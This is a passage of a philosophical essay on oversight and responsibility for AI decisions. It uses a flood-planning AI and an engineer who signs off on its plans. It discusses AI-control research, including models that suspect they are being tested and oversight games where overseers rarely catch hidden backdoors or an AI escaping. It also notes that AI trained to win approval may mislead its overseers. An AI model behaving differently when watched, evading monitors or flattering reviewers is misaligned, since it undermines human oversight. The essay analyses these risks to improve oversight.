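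The bound also holds only if the audited decisions resemble the rest. Auditors have to leave out the decisions that nobody can check, and those are the ones for which people most needed the AI. Suppose nobody can check 100,000 of a million decisions, and the protocol gets half of those wrong. The auditors might still check 300 of the other 900,000, find no errors, and report a bound of 1%, when at least 5% of all the decisions are wrong. Audited decisions may also differ from the rest because models often suspect that they are being tested, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists among the limits of testing only a finished model.

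Overman and Bayati's method for adjusting an AI's caution does not require future cases to resemble past ones, but it can't help with uncheckable decisions either.

### When the AI improves faster than its overseer

A protocol that passed its audits last year may not be adequate for next year's AI. To estimate how quickly oversight gets worse, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one model, the overseer, tries to stop another from misbehaving. For each game, they rated each model separately in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win ten games in eleven. They then compared these ratings with the models' Elo scores on the website Chatbot Arena, which they used as a measure of general ability.

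Engels and colleagues used the fitted trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the overseer in general ability. The overseer may work through intermediate models, checking a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, and the researchers chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
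|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AIs have argued for three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimate, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas players who act at random in the other games almost never win. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens, and debate's levels off at about 50%.

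The trends behind these figures are more useful than the figures. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from greater ability than overseers did, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. The ones that worked were no harder to spot. Protocol designers could look for games like Debate, in which greater ability helps the overseer more than it helps the supervised AI.

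These figures are extrapolated from simple games, and the models deceived each other because their prompts told them to. Wargames was a role-play with a third AI as narrator. The engineer can't use the figures to work out her own protocol's failure rate, but she should expect her evidence to go out of date. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring this by the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to one half. If the authority gets a new planner every year, and each has a 10% chance of defeating the protocol for good, that time is about six and a half years. It would make sense for her approval to name the AI it covers and to lapse when the authority replaces that AI.

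### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Philosophers of science have faced a milder version of this problem with computer simulations. Paul Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque if people, given their limits, could not know everything relevant to justifying its result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, explain this opacity in terms of surveyability, the property that Tymoczko found missing in the four-colour proof. Most simulations are opaque in this sense, and a sceptic could conclude that nobody is justified in believing their results.

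Durán and Formanek reply with a view they call computational reliabilism. It adapts a theory by Alvin Goldman, who also wrote about the novice and the two experts. On this view, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, one that produces true results most of the time. She doesn't have to follow the steps. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

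- verification and validation, i.e. checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results fit the real system
- robustness analysis, which compares the results under different assumptions
- the past successes and failures of such simulations
- the knowledge of experts in the field.

The engineer could collect all four for her flood simulator. None of them requires her to see inside the process, so in principle she could also collect them for the AI planner and the whole protocol.

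*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) argues that reliability in this sense requires more than a good score. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a neural network to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, and it scored about 95% on their measure of accuracy. They checked for obvious faults, for example by retraining it on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, as it should have. Durán still argues that they were not justified in believing anyone was a criminal because of his face. Looking inside the network would not have helped, since they would only have learned which facial features it used. Durán wants three kinds of evidence: technical performance, sound scientific practice in building and using the algorithm, and scrutiny by a wider community.

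This makes the proposal more plausible, because an audit would be only part of the evidence for a protocol. But the example also shows how much reliabilism depends on understanding. People distrust the face classifier despite its score because they know something about crime and faces. If an AI's plan relies on relations that no expert has studied, there may be nobody who knows enough to notice a similar mistake.

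Two papers extend these ideas. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes counting complementarity, where people and an AI do better together than either does alone, as one indicator of a reliable process. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, applies tracking and tracing to scientific tools. In Ratti's version, a tool satisfies tracking if it responds to the standards that scientists in the field accept, and tracing if some of those scientists can use the standards to explain how it reached its result. Biologists can give such an explanation for the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA, but not for a network that detects cancer from an irrelevant mark on the scan.

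Humphreys fears that machine learning could push people out of the centre of science, because they can't translate what a network has learned into their own terms. Ratti replies that scientists keep control of other important parts of the work, and that control comes in degrees. The engineer might similarly have much control over the simulator and the audits but very little over the planner. Partial control may be enough in science, since other researchers can correct a mistake later. But the authority has to decide before the season whether it has enough control to act, and knowing that control comes in degrees doesn't settle that question.

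Critics also object that reliabilism gives little help to someone who disagrees with the machine. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that it can settle whose judgment to follow only if either the system or the human expert is demonstrably more reliable, and that such cases are rare at best and hard to establish. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* uses the example of an opaque AI that predicts whether a patient's breast cancer will return to argue that doctors' knowledge suffers when the stakes are high, the system could be malfunctioning and they can't check its output. All three conditions hold for the flood plan.

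A different objection is that knowledge would not be enough. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that high-stakes uses of machine learning also need moral justification, which people can provide only by putting robust human processes around the machine's outputs. In the prisoner's case, a reliable prediction might justify the board in believing that he would reoffend, but the board would need a further argument to justify keeping him in prison. A good protocol could be one of these processes if it includes more than accuracy tests, such as a way for him to appeal.

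### Committing in advance to defer

If the authority does have a reliable protocol, it has to decide whether the engineer may overrule the result. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that in some situations she should not. People who receive advice from an AI mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow the advice least when it would help them most. Those who know this about themselves should commit in advance to defer to the AI. Himmelreich thinks third parties may make the commitment for them if they don't.

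The nearly full reservoir is such a case. It looks easy to an experienced engineer, but she would get it wrong. A commitment made before the season would protect the town from her misplaced confidence.

A commitment to defer would also remove a safeguard. Suppose the engineer overrules ten of the AI's plans, and nine of them were right. It was still worth letting her overrule them if the one bad plan would have done more damage than her nine mistakes combined. Justifying the commitment therefore requires evidence about how bad the AI's rare mistakes are, as well as how often it is right. The comparison with Odysseus is also somewhat too favorable, because he knew what the danger was and when it would end, while the engineer would be committing herself for circumstances that nobody has foreseen.

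*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) recommends a less rigid arrangement, in which people defer to the AI but stop at checkpoints to look for evidence that it is mistaken or working outside its domain. The authority could combine this with Himmelreich's proposal by agreeing on a list of grounds for overruling the plan, which would include a broken gauge or a jammed gate but not a setting that merely looks odd. The list would have to cover the failures that matter, but it would omit any that nobody foresaw.

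Who answers for the result also depends on who imposes such a rule. An engineer who binds herself to it can answer for that decision. If the authority's board binds her, she lacks the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer, and it would be more reasonable to ask the board to answer for the flood.

### Who checks the procedures now

A few outside organisations have recently begun to examine AI companies' procedures from the inside. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argued for such examinations in September 2026. Outsiders had often tested only the finished model shortly before its release. But companies use their models internally long before that, and many of the risks depend on how well they monitor the models and respond to problems. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it does such work itself, but the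 argument is sound.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the evidence because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. The evaluators are meant to see that evidence and publish their conclusions.

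Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the limits of this arrangement. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it.

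METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can see the disagreement but can't fully judge who was right.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. According to OpenAI's announcement, each assessor must work within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently,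 but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote this before the October announcement, and METR's later disagreement with the company is some evidence of independence, but the point about authority still holds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared the arrangement to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a regulator, while METR can only report what it finds.

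Outside assessors also don't satisfy the tracing condition for a company, even on the lenient reading. METR's staff may understand Anthropic's procedures very well, but Anthropic's managers decide whether to rely on those procedures. If the managers read only METR's conclusions, they are like the commanders who accept responsibility for a weapon whose limits only the programmers know.

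## Does understanding supplied by another AI ground responsibility?

Managers who read only an assessor's conclusions can still question the assessor, and blame one who was careless. Under most oversight protocols, people learn about one AI through another that argues with it, criticises it or summarises its work. Suppose the engineer asks a second AI why the nearly full reservoir should hold its water, and the AI explains that released water would reach the town at the same time as the other tributary's crest. She now seems to understand the decision, but her understanding came from a machine she understands no better than the one that wrote the plan.

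### The relocation argument

Call the AI that wrote the flood plan A, and the AI that explains or checks it B. A sceptic can argue that B has not put the engineer in a position to answer for the plan:

1. Someone can answer for a grave decision only if she understands it.
2. The engineer can't understand A's decision alone, so her grasp of it comes from B.
3. She can rely on B for this only if she understands B well enough to know when it goes wrong.
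4. She doesn't understand B that well, and could do so only with the help of yet another AI.
5. So the responsibility gap has moved from A to B, and a third AI would only move it again.

Someone who prefers the lenient reading of the tracing condition will reject premise 1, because on that reading she has to understand the system rather than each decision. This doesn't help her much, because B is now part of the system and she would have to understand it too.

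*No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work on AI, supports the sceptic in two ways. It describes a condition called moral incapacity, in which the actor whom people try to hold accountable cannot bear moral responsibility, and argues that better engineering won't change this. It also warns that AI systems can remove the conditions for independent moral reasoning in the people who defer to them. If so, B could leave the engineer worse off, because before she asked B she at least knew that she didn't understand the plan and might have refused to sign it.

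The argument is weakest at premise 2, because where the engineer's understanding came from doesn't settle what it now depends on. People learn most of what they understand from someone else, and often no longer need the teacher afterwards. Whether the engineer still needs B depends partly on what she can do with its explanation.

### Where the regress can stop

The regress ends if the engineer reaches something she can accept without consulting another AI, such as a claim she can check herself. B's explanation depends on how long water takes to travel from the dam to the town, so on a dry day she could open the gate for an hour and have a colleague at the bridge time how long the river takes to rise. Premise 3 doesn't apply to this measurement, because it doesn't come from an AI. It would give her a reason of her own, which she could show to a householder who doubts her. But she would have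 tested only one link in the explanation for one reservoir, and B chose which links to mention.

The engineer could also rely on B's track record alone. Babushkina considers this kind of reliance from the decision-maker's perspective in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*. You are deciding whether to adopt an animal you cannot see, and an AI with a high success rate reports that it is very probably a dog. You don't know that the AI looks for snow, like the husky classifier, so its success rate holds only for pictures like those it learned from. Babushkina concludes that responsible decision-makers must evaluate their reasons for believing an AI before they act on its report. A good record therefore gives the engineer grounds for confidence only if she knows what kinds of plan it covers. Even then, she has a reason to believe B but no explanation of why the reservoir should hold its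 water.

If she has neither a check nor a record, she can simply trust B. Burge's entitlement to believe what one is told might justify this, but it does not hold when there are strong reasons for doubt, and developers create such reasons when they train an AI to win approval. Plain trust gives her a belief and perhaps an excuse if things go wrong, but it gives the town nothing.

### Depending on experts

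The best case for relying on B is that people already rely on experts they don't understand. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a layperson can have good reasons for a belief just because she has good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for it. This can hold even if she hasn't done the research, lacks the talent to do it, and can't follow the evidence. Hardwig points out that if such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

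Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then examined more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig suggests that either a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the team as a whole knows it.

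Relying on other people's evidence, as the physicists did, may not be enough for someone responsible for a flood plan. Hardwig also holds that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, and that asking one expert about another only makes the chain longer. (He denies that reasons for trusting an expert are evidence for what the expert says. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that we depend on experts but holds that such reasons can be evidence.) On the physics team, a person was in charge of each measurement and could lose a career by faking it. The engineer's chain may end with A or B, and nobody can call either to account. That matters for responsibility, though it may not matter for what she is entitled to believe.

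Hardwig notes that laypeople's one good way to resist an expert is to show that the expert is biased or dishonest. Such charges matter more coming from a layperson than from a colleague, because a colleague can test the argument itself. The engineer is in the layperson's position, so she should give heavy weight to evidence that B learned to please its reviewers or that it shares a developer with A.

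In other respects the layperson's role suits the engineer badly. According to Hardwig, a rational layperson may raise objections but must let the expert dispose of them, because "the final court of rational appeal belongs solely to one party". If B can dispose of the engineer's objection that the reservoir is too full, her signature seems to add nothing. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that thinking for oneself remains an appropriate ideal for experts. The engineer is the town's expert, and residents who rely on her signature probably assume that she has judged the plan for herself.

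### Testimony or teaching?

Hardwig's argument is about belief and knowledge, and philosophers disagree about whether understanding can pass from one person to another in the same way. Linda Zagzebski wrote in 2008 that it can't, because each person has to do the thinking themselves. A good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope that the student comes to understand. Alison Hills took a similar view in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a father who tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

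Boyd, in *Testifying Understanding*, replies that a listener who already has the right background can grasp how the facts fit together just by taking in what she hears. Someone who knows baseball understands at once when a friend explains that the pitcher let a strong hitter walk to first base because the next hitter is weak. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, also doubts that understanding differs from ordinary knowledge in being an achievement. Someone who comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog chewing on a scrap of it understands what happened without any effort. And learning a plain fact from an expert can be hard work, since the listener has to follow what the expert means and decide whether to believe it.

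For the engineer, the explanation about the two crests is like the baseball example. She knows how floods move down rivers, so B can probably make her understand it in a sentence. Boyd leaves open whether difficult understanding can be passed on this way. If the setting is right because of thousands of small trade-offs, even an expert would find the explanation difficult, and B may be able to tell her only that the setting is right.

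Hills has since listed abilities that come with understanding why something is so. In the reservoir case, the engineer must be able to follow B's explanation and repeat it in her own words. She must also be able to reason from the second crest to the decision to hold water, and from the decision back to the crest, and do the same in similar cases. Hills (2019) also distinguishes two kinds of teaching in *Moral testimony*. Transmission, the familiar kind of learning from testimony, gives the learner second-hand knowledge, while propagation gives her first-hand knowledge.

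B's explanation can do both. The engineer has to take the travel times on B's word unless she measures them, but the explanation can teach her why two crests that arrive together are dangerous. To find out whether it has, someone could switch B off and ask her about a reservoir that B never mentioned. If she gets it right and can say why, B has taught her, and what she learned no longer depends on B's reliability. A student who can follow Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes doesn't need to know whether her teacher was honest. To that extent premise 3 is false, and the engineer can answer for the decision as well as if she had worked out the reason herself.

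But B can't show her in this way that there is nothing else to know. Suppose the reservoir also has to supply the town with drinking water in August, and B mentions only the two crests. The engineer can correctly explain the danger of releasing water. But if the other tributary then ran dry, she would confidently order a release, and the town would run short of water. She still depends on B's word that it has given her all the important reasons. The gap has moved to B after all, though it is much smaller than the sceptic claims, and she can narrow it further by asking people who know the reservoir the same question.

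### When the question is a moral one

Some of the plan's settings depend on value judgments as well as hydrology. Suppose A floods a farm to keep the town dry, and B assures the engineer that this is the right thing to do. Many philosophers who accept an expert's word about hydrology think there is something wrong with taking anyone's word about what is morally right. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) discusses several possible reasons. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or testimony may be unable to pass it on. People may also have a duty to gain moral understanding and use it in their own judgments, and deferring may damage their character.

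*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects the point about understanding to Kant's view that morality requires people to act because of their duty, not merely in line with it. Someone who floods the farm because B approved may do the right thing without acting on the reasons that make it right. The paper also argues that testimony can produce moral understanding if it is cooperative rather than deferential. The engineer would probably learn more by arguing with B about what the authority owes the farmer than by asking B for a verdict.

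The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives people knowledge at best, not understanding, but denies that they would understand more by ignoring it. If the engineer has no idea how to weigh the farm against the town, she loses no understanding by listening to a reliable adviser. That seems right as advice about what she should do, but it doesn't show that she can answer for the choice. The farmer may reasonably accept that she took the travel times from a machine, but he will want a person to explain why his land was chosen for flooding.

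*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. That experience could matter here, because an engineer who once helped a family clear the mud out of their kitchen knows something about floods that even a good explanation from B might not convey.

### Is her ignorance an excuse?

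Suppose the engineer signs without knowing that A and B both had a travel time wrong, and the town floods because of the error. Most accounts of responsibility include an epistemic condition, which says roughly that a person is to blame for a harm only if she knew what she was doing or should have known. The philosophers Michael Zimmerman, in 1997, and Gideon Rosen, in 2003, argued that this condition is much harder to meet than people think. On their view, someone who acts from ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for being ignorant, which requires an earlier failure, such as skipping a test. If she skipped the test because she didn't realise she needed it, she is to blame for that only if there was a still earlier failure, and the chain must end with something she did while believing it was wrong. Rosen thought such moments were so hard to identify that people can rarely be confident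 anyone is to blame.

On this view, B makes the engineer harder to blame. If she signs a plan she knows she doesn't understand, she may well believe she is doing something wrong. Once B gives her a convincing explanation, she can sign with a clear conscience. An oversight protocol could therefore give people excuses by persuading them that they understand, whether or not they do.

Zimmerman and Rosen's conclusion is hard to accept in full, because it also seems to excuse people who are too careless to think about risk. Babushkina takes a stricter view. When you use an AI, you remain free and can find out more, unlike someone with a gun to their head. Unless somebody deceives or forces you, you may be to blame for letting your judgment decline, much as people can be to blame for bad habits they could have changed. An engineer who has approved B's explanations for five seasons without testing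 one has a poor excuse in the sixth season.

### Can the choice of B carry the weight?

Perhaps it is enough that the engineer freely chose to rely on B. Tracing works this way when we blame a drunk driver for choosing to drink. In 2005 Manuel Vargas objected that people often can't foresee where their earlier choices will lead. In one of his examples, a boy sets out to become a jerk because the jerks at school seem popular. Years later, as a manager, he is rude to employees he lays off, without noticing it. Most people would blame him, yet at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen those layoffs.

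John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that he didn't need to foresee the layoffs specifically. He could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, and the layoffs are an example of that. Similarly, the engineer could foresee that B would sometimes approve a bad plan, even if she couldn't foresee this particular mistake about the river.

The answer depends on how general a person's foresight can be and still ground responsibility. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a fully automated car factory where a person only presses the start button. The robots find a part missing, build a substitute from other parts and change the car's design. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible if the car then causes harm, because the person couldn't foresee or control what the robots did. Fischer and Tognazzini could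 answer that anyone who knows the robots improvise can expect them to improvise badly sometimes. But if such general foresight were always enough, people would be to blame for almost anything their machines did, since everyone knows that machines fail.

A reasonable middle position is that she is to blame only if she could have foreseen the kind of failure in enough detail to guard against it. If she knew that B had learned from the same river data as A, she could have foreseen that both might have the same travel time wrong, and she could have measured it. Her choice of B then makes her blameworthy for the flood. But it gives her no reason for having held the water back, since someone can be entirely to blame for choosing a bad adviser without understanding anything the adviser recommended.

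### Answering without understanding

Others reject premise 1 and hold that a person can take on responsibility for a decision she doesn't fully understand. Baum and colleagues defend a version of this view, arguing that people with a stake in a decision are entitled to an answer from whoever had the duty to guard against the harm, even if no technical explanation exists. The engineer might justify the decision, or admit it was wrong but offer an excuse. If she can do neither, she can still acknowledge the harm and apologise.

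The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can be answerable for a harm only if she had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what she did. If the harm was unforeseeable, she had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by their co-author Maximilian Kiener that taking precautions beforehand is already a way of responding to those reasons. Someone who times the water at the bridge in May is responding to the danger of a flood in July, even though she doesn't know one will happen.

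Baum and colleagues also reject the idea that holding one person more responsible leaves less responsibility for the others. The engineer and the company that developed A could each be fully answerable for the same flood, so B's developer could be as well. Adding B would then add people who can answer for the flood, whereas the sceptic sees B only as one more thing that nobody understands. This argument goes beyond Baum and colleagues' own account, which sets aside cases with several interacting AIs or several people in charge.

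In *Epistemic Complicity*, Boult (2024) describes a long-running dispute over whether one person can be responsible for what another does. If a ten-year-old forgets to close the bin and raccoons spread rubbish over the neighbour's yard, it seems fair for the neighbour to hold the father accountable. H. D. Lewis denied that anyone can be responsible, in the ethical sense, for another's conduct, and Joel Feinberg thought there could be no vicarious guilt. Boult sides with those who accept vicarious responsibility, and draws on John Gardner's argument that other people can help you keep a promise by giving full attention to your reason for keeping it, but can't keep it for you. Likewise, B could give full attention to the engineer's reasons for protecting the town, perhaps more than she could herself, but it can't fulfil her duty for her.

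However, someone can be obliged to answer for a system without having anything useful to say about it, and an authority could easily assign someone to sign for systems that nobody can control. Baum and colleagues guard against this by including the decision to use the AI in the duty. If nobody can genuinely oversee a system, the responsible choice is to postpone using it. Their account depends mainly on this condition, because without it the engineer would be little more than a scapegoat.

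A person may also accept responsibility formally without feeling it. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people whose AI left them only one action felt less responsible for the final crash than the others did. Participants rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7, and the ratings differed between the groups (H = 98.87, p < .001, on a rank-based test). The published results don't include average ratings, so the size of the difference is unclear.

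Participants had up to seven seconds to choose and could have shown independence by rejecting every action, but they rarely did. The one-action group did so in 22 of about 700 decisions, and the other groups between 6 and 11 times each. Participants also held the AI and its developer equally responsible, which Faas and colleagues take as a sign that participants treated the AI as a moral agent. The abstract says that restricting people's choices did not change their judgments of the AI, but the results report a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. The experiment restricted actions rather than explanations, but if B explains the plan so persuasively that signing seems to be the only option, the engineer may feel much as the one-action group did.

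The last position is that finding the right person to blame is the wrong goal. Baum and colleagues describe the real task as closing a "control-gap", which means building systems whose risk is morally acceptable. People in the town care more about avoiding a flood than about having someone to blame, and B may make the plan safer whether or not anyone understands B. On this view, the relocation argument addresses the wrong problem. But someone still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and if B supplies the risk estimate, the regress starts again with that estimate.

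### Three versions of B

How much of this matters depends on what B is. Suppose 2% of A's plans contain a serious flaw, and half of these flaws are timing mistakes that send too much water past the town at once. The engineer can choose among three versions of B, none of which ever rejects a sound plan.

| What B is | Share of flawed plans it misses | Flawed plans among those it approves |
|---|---|---|
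| A small program that adds up the flow at the town | 50% | 1.0% |
| An independent AI | 10% | 0.2% |
| A copy of A | 80% | 1.6% |

The small program compares the hourly flow at the town with what the channel can carry. The engineer can read its code in an afternoon and redo any hour's comparison with a calculator, so premise 4 is false and the regress stops with her. The program also shows her the two crests, so she can see why the reservoir has to hold its water. As with a proof checker, she has to make sure it checks the right thing. It catches every timing mistake but no other kind of flaw, and she can tell the town this.

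The independent AI lets through a fifth as many flawed plans as the small program, but the engineer can't say why it approves a plan. Someone who cares only about acceptable risk should prefer the AI, while someone who thinks that responsibility requires understanding should prefer the program despite the higher risk. The authority can avoid the choice by using both. If the AI misses 10% of the flaws that the program can't detect, about 0.1% of the approved plans will still be flawed. The engineer would then understand one part of the checking and rely on B for the rest, much as she relies on a good hydrologist. Where B's explanations are simple enough, she can learn from them and no longer need B. Where they aren't, B's developer could answer for the checking alongside her, provided the contract and the law allow the town to question the developer.

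The copy of A is the worst choice on every account. If A estimates that water takes twelve hours to reach the town when it really takes eighteen, the copy will explain the plan fluently using the same wrong figure, and its agreement will look like confirmation. The copy adds a link to Hardwig's chain but no new evidence. It might still be a good teacher, since the engineer could take the figure from its explanation, time the water at the bridge and discover the mistake both AIs made. If she doesn't check, she has little excuse, because anyone could foresee that a copy would share A's errors. The town could fairly blame her for relying on it, and she still couldn't correctly explain why the reservoir held its water.
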